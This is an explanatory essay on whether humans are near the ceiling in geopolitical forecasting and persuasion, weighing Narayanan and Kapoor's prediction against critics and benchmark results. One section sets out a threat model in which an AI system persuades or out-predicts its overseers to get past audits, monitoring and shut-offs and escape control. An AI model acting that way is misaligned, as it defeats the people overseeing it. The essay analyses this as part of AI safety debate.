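# Are humans near the ceiling in forecasting and persuasion?

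## The 2025 prediction and the terms needed to judge it

Forecasting means putting probabilities on future events, such as the result of an election or the outbreak of a war. Persuasion means trying to change what other people believe or do. A computer beat the human chess champion in 1997, and people have argued ever since about which other skills computers will surpass people in, and by how much. For forecasting and persuasion, part of the answer depends on how much room there is to do better than the best people. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. If elections are enough like coin flips, a machine with far more information than any analyst would still forecast them about as well as a good analyst does.

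The best-known claim that people are already near the ceiling in forecasting and persuasion comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April. They argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, is a tool that may transform the economy but that people can and should keep under control. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades because firms and institutions change slowly. Electric dynamos, for example, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their factories around them. Their follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal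 technology* (2025), emphasizes that benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use, so people have many chances to shape them. The prediction about forecasting and persuasion supports the essay's argument about control, because AI systems are easier to control if they will not be much more capable than people who use AI, and easier still if they never become superhuman at persuasion.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

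Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can leave people behind, as it did in chess, in only a few real-world mental tasks. They think many others have high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from chance, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They have teams particularly in mind, especially teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They set no date, but Ren and Khoja, who expect the prediction to fail, read it in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (2025) as covering at least a decade.

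Nearly every phrase in the prediction affects what would refute it, starting with "meaningfully". Even the best human forecaster sometimes has a bad day, as the blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, so an AI that never tires could presumably gain at least a fraction of a percent. A lead that small would not contradict the prediction, but one that held over several hundred questions and was big enough to change a government's or an investor's decisions would. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a grey area between the two, since they are not sure how much allowance to make for "well-known but minor human limitations" such as poor calibration in forecasting (explained below) or limited patience in persuasion. Suppose an AI system beat a panel of experts only because the experts habitually said 90% when they should have said 80%. A simple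 correction to the panel's numbers would close the gap, so it is hard to say whether the prediction would have failed.

The prediction is about "trained humans," so the general public is the wrong comparison. AI systems had already passed the general public by late 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025 the median member of the public had dropped to 22nd place on ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI and human forecasters, while the best human forecasters still outperformed the AI systems. To contradict the prediction, a system has to beat people with practice and a track record. In forecasting, that means professional forecasters, and in persuasion, people such as canvassers or competitive debaters.

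The bracket about teams raises the human standard further. The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, replied to them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply accepts the bracket as a fair description of the best current human practice, and mentions the algorithms that the forecasting website Metaculus uses to weight and combine its users' forecasts, and Squiggle, a tool for building probability models. The word "particularly" means that Narayanan and Kapoor make the claim about trained people in general but hold it most firmly for teams. An AI system that beat each superforecaster individually but lost to their pooled forecast would therefore weaken the general claim but not the claim about teams. It is also unclear whether a language model counts as a "simple automated tool". If the human side could consult the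 same models as its opponent, the contest would mostly measure what people add to AI, rather than whether AI can outperform them.

The phrase "geopolitical events" excludes sports results and share prices, so a trading program that makes money on either is irrelevant. Benchmarks often mix these categories. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that some of ForecastBench's questions concern new geopolitical situations with little data, while others ask for the price of a commodity on a given day or the number of casualties in a continuing war. Questions of the second kind come with a series of past numbers, and extrapolating it is a rather different skill from forecasting a new situation. The relevant test is whether AI leads on questions like who will win an election in Nepal or whether the United States will attack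 Iran.

Ren and Khoja turned the forecasting half into a question with a deadline. They gave a 60% probability that by the end of November 2026 AI systems would meaningfully outperform most trained humans, working without AI assistance, at forecasting geopolitical events. AI systems could qualify either by beating superforecasters or by scoring better than well-regarded platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket on a representative set of questions. This is a sensible way to make the dispute checkable, but the target is easier than the original. Most trained humans are easier to beat than the best teams, and a platform's crowd includes many amateurs. A "yes" would count against Narayanan and Kapoor but not refute them.

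The condition on persuasion, that people act against their own self-interest, is probably the most demanding. Narayanan and Kapoor explain it using the safety tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of those tests, researchers only asked participants whether they believed a claim after talking with an AI system, so the participants gave up nothing. In others, participants gave up something small, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity, and people often give to charity without being persuaded. By this reasoning, even a result like the one in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where AI systems raised more real money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, does not meet the condition. To meet it, an AI system would have to do something like talk employees into handing over their passwords, or savers into ruinous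 investments, clearly more often than skilled human con artists did with the same kind of people. No ethics board would readily approve that experiment, so this half of the prediction is hard to refute even if it is false.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast that can be scored gives a probability for a precise event with a deadline, such as "7% that the rate of colds in the United States halves by 2040". The event must be precise so that someone can later rule whether it happened. One forecaster's score is not very informative on its own. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that "it gets 85% of questions right" means little without knowing how hard the questions were, since anyone can score 100% on whether the sun will rise. People can instead put the same questions to several forecasters and compare the results.

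Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 events she puts at 70% will occur. Calibration is desirable but easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Good forecasters also discriminate, which means they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

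The Brier score rewards both qualities. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, and a forecaster's score is the average over all questions. Lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens, a useful mark to keep in mind. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure, so scores from two studies are not always on the same scale.)

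The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, an event that she put at 80% and that then occurs gives −0.22, and a perfect score is 0, so higher is better. The practical difference from the Brier score lies in how harshly it treats confident mistakes:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
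|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 99% chance gets a Brier penalty about 50% larger than one who gave it 80%, and a log penalty nearly three times as large. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity. Changing the scoring rule can therefore change which of two forecasters ranks higher, especially on questions about rare events such as the outbreak of a war.

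In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs. A price of 62 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins implies that she has roughly a 62% chance of winning. Kalshi and Polymarket are the best-known prediction markets. Metaculus instead collects forecasts directly and combines them.

A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already found that supposed experts predicted political events poorly. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a series of forecasting tournaments. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes them as covering a wide range of geopolitical questions. Tetlock's team gave the name "superforecasters" to roughly the top 2% of its participants. The term can apply to a retired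 civil servant who finishes in that group after a year of questions on sanctions, coups and elections, but not to a famous columnist with no recorded forecasts.

### How to score persuasion

Researchers measure persuasion by randomly assigning people to a conversation or message meant to persuade them, or to a control group that gets an unrelated conversation or none. Afterwards, they ask both groups the same question or observe what they do. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' averages. If 10% of the control group and 14% of the people who talked with an AI system sign a petition, the effect is 4 percentage points. Researchers usually measure attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100. If the control group averages 50 and the other group averages 58, the effect is 8 points.

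The control group matters because some people would have signed anyway. A ratio alone doesn't show how many people were persuaded. An AI system that is "three times as effective" as a human may have raised the share who sign by 3 percentage points where the human raised it by 1, or by 30 points where the human raised it by 10. That difference matters to anyone worried about manipulation. Since the prediction compares AI with trained people, a test of it needs one group that hears the AI system and another that hears a skilled human, ideally alongside a control group that hears neither.

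### Reducible and irreducible error

Coins make the central idea of the dispute exact. Suppose that an event has a true probability q and a forecaster says p. Her expected Brier score is then

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is her reducible error. She can shrink it by learning more or thinking better, and it is zero when p = q. The second term, the irreducible error, does not depend on p, so she cannot change it.

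With a fair coin, q is 0.5 and the irreducible error is 0.25. The best possible forecast is 50%, so a schoolchild who says 50% can expect the same score as a superintelligence. If the coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, the irreducible error is 0.09. A newcomer who assumes that the coin is fair says 50% and has an expected score of 0.25, of which 0.16 is reducible. After watching a few dozen flips he might say 80%, which lowers his expected score to 0.10. Only 0.01 of that is reducible, although he will always be wrong about one flip in ten on average.

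The claim about geopolitics is that the best forecasters are in the position of the person who has watched the flips. But an election happens only once, so nobody can look up its q, and the value of q depends on what information counts as available. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with an asteroid, YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade mostly reflects how unknowable the future is, and that more observation is unlikely to settle it. The AI Futures Project thinks the two cases differ only in degree, because currently unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also be decisive for war. If the Project is right, some of what looks like chance in world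 politics is a lack of information or insight, and better forecasters could remove part of it.

The phrase "irreducible error" fits persuasion less exactly. The nearest equivalent is the share of listeners whom no argument would move to act, and nobody has a formula for calculating it.

People have taken three positions on the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that trained people already forecast and persuade about as well as is possible, given the role of chance. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the same is true of "a surprising number of tasks". Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project grant that some error is irreducible but see "no reason to place this at the human level". Alexander has since put the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI systems will go far beyond the best human forecasters. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study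 that found prediction markets improve little on simple statistical models, argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that forecasting is close to its ceiling but is the exception, and that AI will in time become "wildly superhuman at most things".

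## The case that humans are close to the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on their view that human ability grows through better knowledge and tools. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject the scale of intelligence on which people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at thinking, often rank species and place a future AI system far above us. They doubt that anyone can measure intelligence across species in one dimension, and they think AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare an AI system with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which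 the system is more intelligent than those people.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point in response to Alexander, who objected that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for accurate forecasts. In their September 2025 follow-up, they replied that they had never meant a biological limit. The forecasters they have in mind work in teams and have polls, statistics and training.

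### Where more computation helps

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that people are slow, and that this is why they lose to computers at chess. A player can see everything she needs to know on the board, but she can't examine enough positions in the time she has. The gap is now so wide that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real-world jobs depend so heavily on speed. When a job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole system.

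Narayanan debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, on Bankless' podcast *LIMITLESS* (2025). Narayanan said that most tasks are like writing, not chess. He argued that faster calculation would not help a writer much, because readers disagree about what good writing is, the writer's knowledge of the world is incomplete, and there is "only so much that you can make a piece of text persuasive".

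He and Kapoor think forecasting is like writing in this respect, since the calculations in it are fairly simple. Suppose that a candidate leads by 2 points on the eve of an election, and that the errors in polling averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A spreadsheet can calculate from those two numbers that she has a 69% chance of winning, and a data centre would get the same answer. If pollsters halved their error, the same lead would mean an 84% chance, so better polling would improve forecasts a good deal.

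Real forecasters also have to decide which polls to trust and whether this year's polls are all missing the same voters. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that trained teams with simple tools can do this well enough to get "(almost) all the juice there is to squeeze". This is the weakest step in their argument, because these decisions take judgment and they offer little evidence that human and machine judgment have the same limit. They do cite a 2020 study by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, in which 160 research teams used detailed survey data to predict how families' lives would turn out, including children's school grades. The best models were only slightly better than a very simple one. But the study was about families, not governments, and one survey reveals less than someone could in principle find out.

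Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that claims about irreducible error are "entirely conditional on information sets". Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point. They say that the irreducible error of forecasting is not fixed and that better polling lowers it. They add that people can get better at using the data, perhaps with help from AI-enabled research on forecasting.

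This makes their claim more plausible but harder to test. If an AI system found a better way to forecast coups and human teams learned it within a few months, the system would lose its lead, which would be consistent with their claim. The claim would be wrong if the system kept its lead because people could not copy its method, as has happened with chess programs.

### Chance, thin data and stubborn people

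*Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts essay that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, interprets their view of why world politics has so much irreducible error. On its reading, an election depends on too many factors, which affect each other in chaotic ways. For example, a candidate's blunder changes the news coverage, which changes donations, which change how many advertisements she can buy. On this view, even "a brain the size of a data center" could not trace these effects much better than analysts do today.

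Human affairs also differ from eclipses because people react to forecasts. A government told there is a 60% chance of an invasion next month may move troops to the border, and then the invasion may not happen. Alexander expects political consultants to ask AI forecasters how a given advertisement would change their candidate's chances. If both campaigns do this, each will undo part of what the other gains, and the result may be about as uncertain as before. But a forecast that an intelligence agency keeps secret doesn't provoke a reaction until somebody acts on it, and a good forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance.

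A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that any profit from superhuman forecasts would disappear once everyone in the market used similar forecasters. That is probably right, but the profit would disappear because prices already reflected the better forecasts. This would limit how much forecasters could earn, but not necessarily how accurate they could be.

Scarce data is a more serious obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two sound ways to estimate a probability, either by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do, or by using an exact model, as a poker player can. They think neither works for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so estimates of it often differ by orders of magnitude. Much the same is true of a war between nuclear powers. An AI system that read every archive in the world would still find only a handful of close calls to learn from.

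Practice is also scarce. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only three hours to become better than any human in history, according to Second Thoughts, but a system learning to forecast elections has to wait for elections to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor add that learning more about society often requires experiments on people, which societies probably won't allow AI developers to scale up quickly. These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but slow progress may still take AI far beyond human ability.

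Rare events also make it hard to see which forecaster is better. Suppose a type of border clash has a 1% chance of turning into a war, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 2%. The second forecaster's estimate is twice the true risk, which could matter a great deal to a defence ministry, but her expected Brier score is only 0.0001 worse. The difference would reach two standard errors only after about 1,600 independent questions of this kind, including some 16 wars. On such questions, the prediction could go unrefuted for a very long time even if it were false.

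The supposed limit on persuasion is the listener's resistance. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that humans have had 300,000 years to evolve a suspicion of shamans and leaders. This is speculation, but it fits the common experience that people become warier the more they stand to lose. Someone who would happily agree with a stranger about farm subsidies may well phone a relative before sending the stranger her savings. Organizations have defences too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the email filters, browser warnings and staff training that already protect companies against phishing (fake messages meant to steal passwords), and point out that these can work whether a human or an AI system wrote the message.

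Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has not become the powerful means of manipulating elections that many people expected. Their December 2024 essay on 78 election deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI) concluded that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". The essay covers what people did with the tools of 2024, so it is weak evidence of how persuasive an AI system could be in a long conversation. Skilled con artists already persuade some people. If humans are at the ceiling, no person or AI could persuade the rest, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

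### What the cap does for human control

Narayanan and Kapoor say little about why they picked forecasting and persuasion, beyond saying that both figure in "prominent hopes and fears" about AI. Governments and investors would like a machine that can predict the future, and stories about AI escaping from its makers often feature a machine that can talk anyone into anything. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

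The cap matters most for their argument about safety. They describe a scenario in which AI systems become more capable, use their capabilities to gain power, and then escape human control. They expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, so they want to keep capable systems from gaining much power. They recommend methods including audits, continuous monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving each program only the access it needs.

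People operate all of these controls. Someone has to read the audit, grant the access and leave the alarm on. A system that could persuade its overseers to act against their own interests might get past controls it could not break technically. A system that could predict its overseers' decisions much better than they could predict its own would also have a large advantage. If AI systems can do neither, the controls are much more likely to hold, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the control problem "much more tractable" in that case.

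The cap would also slow AI progress. Second Thoughts argues that if most important problems are like elections, AI systems won't be miraculously good at business strategy or at choosing which lines of AI research to pursue. That would weaken the feedback loop in *AI 2027*, where AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. In the Bankless debate, Kokotajlo replied that superintelligence only requires AI to be somewhat better than the best humans at every important task. Narayanan asked why being a little better would lead to a dramatic acceleration, and Kokotajlo pointed to speed. He and his co-authors assumed AI researchers running at about 30 times human speed, and estimated that they would make AI research roughly 25 times faster. So even if Narayanan is right about how good a single judgment can be, he needs a further argument about how much AI would gain from making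 many judgments quickly. He argued that limited knowledge of the world would hold AI systems back however fast they ran.

If humans are not close to the limit, the economic part of the normal-technology thesis would probably still stand. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one set and doubt the other. An AI system that beat every human team on forecasting questions about wars would not make hospitals adopt software any faster. Even on safety, they hold that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, in laws and institutions. But their case for control would lose one of its supports, and the loss would be serious if superhuman persuasion were real.

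### Reeves: the same ceiling, a different conclusion

Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but in Astral Codex Ten he calls their forecasting prediction "a great test case". He reasons that if AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then levels off, the human level may be special, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for the near future. If AI keeps improving far beyond the best humans, he thinks people should worry that it will do so in other skills too.

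Daniel Reeves disputed this in AGI Friday in July 2026. He thinks Alexander extrapolates too readily from AI's recent progress in forecasting. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks that forecasting has a lot of irreducible error and that fairly simple methods already get close to it. He cites his 2010 study of prediction markets and suggests that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. He expects AI to become only "slightly superhuman" at forecasting, but he limits this to the next couple of years, before AI matches people across the board, and allows that "all bets are off for an actual superintelligence".

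Reeves rejects the step from forecasting to everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as the exception and forecasting as typical of many real-world tasks, while Reeves thinks the reverse. In July 2026 he described AI as "shooting past the best humans at much of math and coding", and he takes those fields, along with chess, as a warning of what will happen in most others. He compares Narayanan and Kapoor to people who claim that superintelligence is unlikely to matter because AI is not on track to beat humans at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill and so can't show whether one player is more capable than another.

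Suppose you are 50% confident that AI will soon surpass people at most skills. If you agree with Reeves that AI forecasting will probably level off near the best humans whether or not that happens, you might put the chance of a plateau at 90% either way. Seeing a plateau should then leave you at 50%. If you agree with Alexander that the skills go together, you might put the chance of a plateau at 90% if AI will not surpass people at most skills and at only 30% if it will. Seeing a plateau should then lower your confidence to 25%. Alexander and Reeves could therefore agree on the result of a forecasting contest and still draw different conclusions about the future of AI. If AI forecasting instead rose well above the best humans, that would refute a premise that Reeves shares with Narayanan and Kapoor.

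Reeves tentatively accepts persuasion as a meaningful test, although he did not believe AI models' claims that AI was already superhuman at it. These views are consistent if persuasion depends on skill much more than Candy Land does.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI systems can practise maths and coding on their own, much as AlphaZero practised, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. The rest of a programmer's job is harder to check. Narayanan said in the Bankless debate that software engineers may end up spending most of their time finding out what clients need, and in June 2026 he and Kapoor published an essay called *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. Their dispute with Reeves is therefore about work that nobody can check so quickly, such as choosing a research problem or running a company. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people with AI tools to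 keep up with AI systems in most work of that kind, while Reeves expects AI to overtake them eventually.

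## The case that the limit lies well above the best humans

Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project agree that chance limits what any forecaster can do, but they ask why that limit should be where the best people happen to be today. The fastest runner manages about 25 miles an hour, and they note that nobody would conclude that this is also the speed of light. The comparison makes their position clear but does little to support it, because everyone already knows that the physical limit on speed is far above any runner. In noughts and crosses, any careful adult plays perfectly, so no machine can do better. Alexander and his co-authors have to show that forecasting wars and elections is more like running than like noughts and crosses.

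### Larger populations, better performers

They first argue that there is no single "human level". In their example, the most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the most skilled in the world. They describe talent as long-tailed, meaning that extreme performers are more common, and further ahead of everyone else, than a bell curve would predict. As the population grows, people keep appearing who surpass everyone before them.

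How much the best performer improves as the population grows depends on how skill is distributed. If skill followed a bell curve, the best of 100 people would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. Successive large increases in population would therefore bring smaller improvements. If the distribution had a long enough tail, the improvements might not shrink.

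But a ceiling on scores can hide differences in talent. The village champion at noughts and crosses is as good as the world champion, however gifted the world champion is. If the limit on forecasting were just above today's best, the top forecasters' scores would bunch together just below it. So the argument works only if scores at the top, and not just talents, are spread out. Tournament records can show whether they are.

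The argument is stronger when applied to people nobody has tested. Most children run races, so the world has probably found many of its fastest sprinters, but very few people have ever had their forecasts scored. According to Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company considers certifying people as superforecasters only after they have answered at least 100 questions on its public site. The best potential forecaster alive has probably never entered a tournament, so the best recorded human performance is probably below what people can do, though perhaps only slightly.

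### Records that keep falling

The Project also appeals to history. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters without software in 2020, and would have been wrong each time. The dates are rough, since the name "superforecaster" came out of a tournament that began in 2011. The Project asks whether someone in 500,000 BC would have declared *Homo erectus* the best possible forecaster.

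A broken record proves that the old mark was not the limit, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is. A reader of the post made this objection using runners. Suppose one generation beats the previous mile record by 4 seconds and the next beats that new record by 2. If each improvement is half the one before, records will keep falling forever, but all the later improvements will add up to only 2 more seconds. To tell this case from one with plenty of room, you need to know the size of each step. The Project doesn't give sizes, although Alexander tried to estimate some in a later post.

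The move from pundits to superforecasters was partly a discovery, because Tetlock kept score and found people who were already good. A carefully chosen panel might have done nearly as well in 1980 if anyone had assembled one. The later steps came from better ways to combine forecasts and build models. The paper's baseball example is similar. Mark McGwire may not have been a better player than Ty Cobb, but McGwire with steroids certainly outperformed Cobb without them. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, since people took every step so far.

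### Evolution and thin data

According to the Project, there is no particular reason to think that human brains reached the limit, since life on the African savanna never selected people for accurate forecasts. The Project adds that if people did evolve higher intelligence in response to farming over the past 10,000 years, the earlier brain was clearly not the best possible one, and there is no reason to think that this short, recent round of selection produced the best one either.

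The evolutionary argument works against anyone who thinks humans forecast well because their brains are close to perfect. It has much less force against Narayanan and Kapoor, who replied that they had never meant a biological limit. Evolution did not select people for predicting coin flips either, yet nobody can beat a person who says 50%, because that limit comes from the coin and is the same for every brain.

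*The Project* suggests a separate answer to the problem of scarce data, which is that AI systems could learn to get more out of each example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, and people differ enormously in how much explanation they need. According to *The Project*, there is no reason why the best possible learner should be human. It also notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, from which a sufficiently efficient system might learn a great deal about society.

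The driving example has two weaknesses. A reader who teaches motorcycle riding objected that his students turn the handlebars correctly without being told how, even though the correct movement is counterintuitive. He suspects that they already have some of the necessary mental machinery, in which case they aren't learning everything from a few examples. A new driver also finds out within a second that she has steered badly, while a forecaster may wait a year to find out whether a forecast was right.

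Developers can partly avoid the wait to find out whether a forecast was right. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a startup can give its system a snapshot of past data, see how different instructions would have changed its forecast of an event that has since happened, then wipe the system's memory and run it again. People can't practise this way because they can't forget what happened. The method should help most with frequent events and least with rare ones, such as wars between nuclear powers.

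### Mistakes that someone could fix

A forecaster that matched the best humans while still making avoidable mistakes would be better evidence that forecasts can be more accurate than theirs. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes something like this in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He thinks AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters, although they can't open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply probability, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. He expects developers to fix the web page problem fairly easily, and infers that the systems are not close to their ceiling. If he is right that they have nearly caught up, fixing their mistakes could put them ahead. He doesn't measure how much each mistake reduces accuracy, however, and the effect could be small.

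There is a way to put a minimum on it. If two forecasters give probabilities p₁ and p₂ for an event, the Brier score of their average forecast is better than the average of their two scores by exactly

(p₁ − p₂)² / 4.

Suppose an AI system and a human team have equal scores over many questions, but their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. Averaging the forecasts would improve on both scores by about 0.01, so at least that much of each one's error is reducible. If the forecasts typically differ by 5 points, the gain is less than 0.001. Large disagreement therefore proves that neither has reached the limit, though two forecasters who agree closely may also be far from it if they share the same mistakes. But a human team could get the gain by consulting the AI system, the sort of partnership Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

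### The parallel with chess

Olivia Helens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, sees a precedent for this debate in chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov, the world champion, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2 and lost the rematch the following year. He then promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team, and still argued in 2017 that such teams beat the strongest program alone. Helens thinks the human partner had become useless by around 2013.

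She accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of repeating two of the chess players' mistakes by treating intelligence as too vague to compare and a person with a machine as the relevant competitor. She objects that the second makes the claim true by definition. If the unit is "human plus AI", every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the human, so AI can never pull ahead. This is a fair criticism of how they define the contest, but it applies less to their forecasting prediction, which allows the human side only "simple automated tools".

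The chess parallel shows that experts can badly misjudge how soon a machine will overtake them, and that a human partner can be useful for years and then stop being useful. It can't show that forecasting has as much room above the human level as chess had. Levy and Kasparov doubted that machines would catch up with them, and they could have been wrong about that whether or not they played nearly perfect chess.

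Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' advantage at chess to speed, but Helens offers two examples where she thinks speed was not the obstacle. In predicting the shapes of proteins, she says, humans got stuck at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Her other example is that AI systems have proved theorems that people had worked on for years. These cases count against the general claim that humans are near the limit in most real-world mental tasks. They are less informative about elections, because proteins fold in much the same way every time and true theorems stay true.

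Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting. Helens goes too far in calling this prediction "baseless" and already on the way to being falsified. Her evidence at the time was that AI systems had passed the median member of the public and were on course to match superforecasters by mid-2027, which would not contradict the prediction.

### Charismatic leaders

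The Project uses the village example for persuasion too. It argues that someone who had never left the village could not have predicted people as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan, so it would be a mistake to place the limit at the most persuasive person anyone has seen. This argument is weaker for persuasion than for forecasting, because few people have had their forecasts scored, while historians can compare prophets, politicians and swindlers from thousands of years.

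The examples also don't fit the prediction well. Most of Jobs's customers wanted his products, and about four in ten voters chose someone else in Reagan's 1984 landslide. Cult leaders would fit better, since some have persuaded followers to give up their property or their lives. They show that a few people can be far more persuasive than the rest of us, at least with followers who sought them out and stayed for years. They also set a high standard for an AI system to beat.

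Helens's more direct evidence has gaps. She cites a 2025 study in which the language model GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates, but its opponents gave up nothing by changing their minds. She also mentions press reports that link chatbots to several suicides and to a man's attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These people acted against their own interests. But so many people talk to chatbots that some will already be in crisis, and individual cases can't show that a chatbot is more dangerous than a manipulative person would have been.

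### Forecasting as the test case

The Project is not very confident about forecasting. It says that Narayanan and Kapoor "have chosen their example well", that the remaining room "may not be very much", and that a ceiling near the human level is more plausible here than in energy generation. In a footnote it admits that the limits "could be anywhere (including exactly where we are now)". It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor give little evidence either way, though most of its own arguments also offer little evidence. The concession does little harm to its wider case, because it expects AI systems to start improving themselves within two to ten years. It also points out that even a system no cleverer than the brightest humans could run many times faster, in as many copies as its owners wanted.

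If a ceiling is most plausible in forecasting, an AI system that forecast far better than the best humans would be strong evidence that the human level isn't special. That is the appeal of the test Alexander proposed in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026. A plateau near the best humans would support Narayanan and Kapoor, and continued progress would count against them. Alexander expected to have "a good idea" of the answer within a year and a decisive one after two, by July 2028.

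His timetable comes from a trend line. He estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31 on a scale used by Metaculus, that the site's professional forecasters scored about 36, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. If the trend continued, AI would be about 6 points ahead by July 2027 and about 17 ahead a year later. If humans are near the limit, AI would still be close to 36. A 17-point gap should be hard to miss, but a 6-point gap could easily leave people arguing about which questions were fair.

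They might also argue about which humans count. Good Judgment insists that the Metaculus professionals are not its Superforecasters, whose forecasts come from a team process. An AI system could level off above the first group and below the second. If AI systems stopped improving at forecasting and everything else in the same year, the most likely explanation would be slower progress in AI. A plateau in forecasting would be better evidence of a ceiling if the same models were still getting much better at mathematics and programming.

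By December 2026 the results could not yet distinguish between Alexander's two scenarios, which both predict that AI will draw level with people and differ only in what happens next. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in the same month as Alexander's proposal, and in September an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time. On a separate head-to-head score, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found a team of ten professionals ahead of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The small change since spring could be the start of a plateau or just noise.

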